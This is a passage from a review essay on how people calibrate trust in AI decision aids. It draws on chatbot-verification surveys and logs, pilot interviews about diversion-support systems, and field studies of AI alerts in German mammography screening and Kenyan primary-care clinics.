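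Finally, Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were right, so we can't tell whether users were right to challenge an answer, or calculate a d′ from the data.

### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

The 94.7% in the survey is the share of people who verify at least occasionally, while the 28.7% in the logs is a share of answers, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The logs also don't record online searches, the most popular method in the survey. Both results are consistent with most people checking now and then, mostly outside the chat.

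The evidence on hedges is harder to reconcile. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people were noticeably less likely to agree with medical answers that opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", even when those phrases were placed at random. In the logs, uncertain language made little difference. This may be partly because the software counted any uncertain phrase anywhere in an answer, including phrases much easier to miss than an opening "I'm not sure". By that standard, 62% of Grok's answers were uncertain. A cue that appears in most answers does little to single out the doubtful ones, and users may learn to skip over it.

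Survey respondents said that looking at the chatbot's sources was one of their main ways of checking its answers, but most participants in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment never opened a source. The logs don't record clicks, so they can't show whether people typically open sources.

### Pilots who did not want to calibrate

All of this evidence concerns people who usually have time to check. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) asked eight professional pilots about choosing where to land when a passenger has a heart attack, a decision that may leave very little time. The pilots saw two mock-ups. One ranked the surrounding airports and recommended the best. The other made no recommendation but flagged problems throughout the flight at each airport, such as a storm or a slippery runway.

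Seven of the eight pilots said they would use such a system only if they could rely on it. They did not want to wonder during an emergency whether it was right. When the interviewers suggested that the system might lack some information, one pilot replied, "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself." *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the first three interviews, more strongly described pilots as refusing to calibrate their trust during an emergency.

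Yet six of the eight also said they would double-check the system, and five said they would make their own decision first. Zhang, Storath and colleagues reconcile these statements by suggesting that pilots want to fit the system into their own decision-making without making questioning it their main task. I think timing also explains much of it. A pilot can learn a system's weaknesses on quiet flights and use that knowledge in an emergency, but not if the system only appears in emergencies. One pilot had made only four or five diversions in 12 years, far fewer than the 50 trials people needed to learn an easy confidence signal in Li and Steyvers's experiment.

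The pilots did want some trust cues. They asked where the data came from and how old it was, but showed little interest in how the software worked. A pilot can use the age of a weather report immediately, without having to judge the algorithm.

One pilot in the first three interviews mentioned a different reason to follow a certified system: a screenshot of its advice could help in court. That incentive could lead even someone with perfectly calibrated trust to over-rely on the system.

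These were reactions to mock-ups that the pilots did not fly with, and opinions shifted as the study grew. The paper on the first three pilots suggested that they preferred unobtrusive hints, but in the full group five preferred the ranking and two the hints. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots used an aid in a simulator and benefited from a continually updated display of its confidence. In a later study, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots made a series of diversion decisions with different versions of a support system. Continuous hints helped them think beyond the system's limits, and adding recommendations to the hints made their decisions faster.

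### Warnings in working clinics

Clinicians are similarly interested but cautious. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79% of the acute-care clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. Many radiologists in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) saw false alarms as a major obstacle to using a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain.

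False alarms can outnumber true ones even when a tool is accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the tool catches 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. It is right on about 95% of all scans, but it raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. A radiologist who doubts most of its alarms is therefore well calibrated. The survey also suggests that radiologists welcome the tool when it agrees with them and hesitate when it does not. This is less sensible, because the tool can correct a radiologist's mistake only when it disagrees with the radiologist.

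Field studies can show what clinicians do with warnings. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. Some of the authors work for Vara, the company that makes the AI. The software shows its assessment only when its confidence is high. It tags the least suspicious scans "normal". If a radiologist judges a scan unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, the software then shows an alert and marks the suspicious area. Like Okamura and Yamada's warnings, the alert depends on what the person has just done.

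Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them (48%), so they evidently did not accept the alerts automatically. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. It will take years of follow-up to learn how many of the women whose alerts they rejected had cancer, so it is not yet known whether the radiologists accepted the right alerts.

In the group with AI support, doctors also recalled 1,905 women for further tests although the AI had tagged their scans "normal". Of these women, 20 (1%) had cancer, compared with about 17% of the other women recalled. By that measure the tag was a very informative cue, but recalling these women still found 20 cancers. Not all of these recalls involved overruling the AI, since often only one of the two radiologists reading a scan could see the tag.

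The radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal", 30 seconds on scans without a tag and 99 seconds on those with an alert. They may have directed their attention as the cues suggested, although scans tagged "normal" are probably quicker to read anyway.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. The study was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, sometimes after seeing the "normal" tag, and Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically.

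Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The team came from Penda Health, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool uses, with one member from Nairobi County. The tool reviews a clinician's notes during a visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern or red for a safety problem that the clinician must acknowledge. The designers reserved red for cases where harm was likely or would be severe, so that red alerts would usually be right. A clinician therefore can't tell from the colour alone whether the likelihood of harm or its severity prompted a red alert.

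Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid the problems before the tool flagged them. This is a benefit if the alerts were right, but it concerns the clinicians' own practice, not their ability to judge the AI.

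Penda had also seen the opposite problem with an earlier version, when clinicians had to request feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits. An audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice, but it found many cases where clinicians did not act on correct feedback. The new version ran automatically. In early tests it gave too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories, so its designers made the threshold for them more lenient, aware that clinicians might start to ignore alerts that came too often.

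Neither the German study nor the Kenyan one compared an AI that gave warnings with the same AI without them, so they can't show how much the cues contributed. Both also took place in conditions far more favourable than those of the coalition operation Tomsett and colleagues describe. The clinicians used one system repeatedly, had training or support in using it, and worked on the kinds of cases its designers had planned for.
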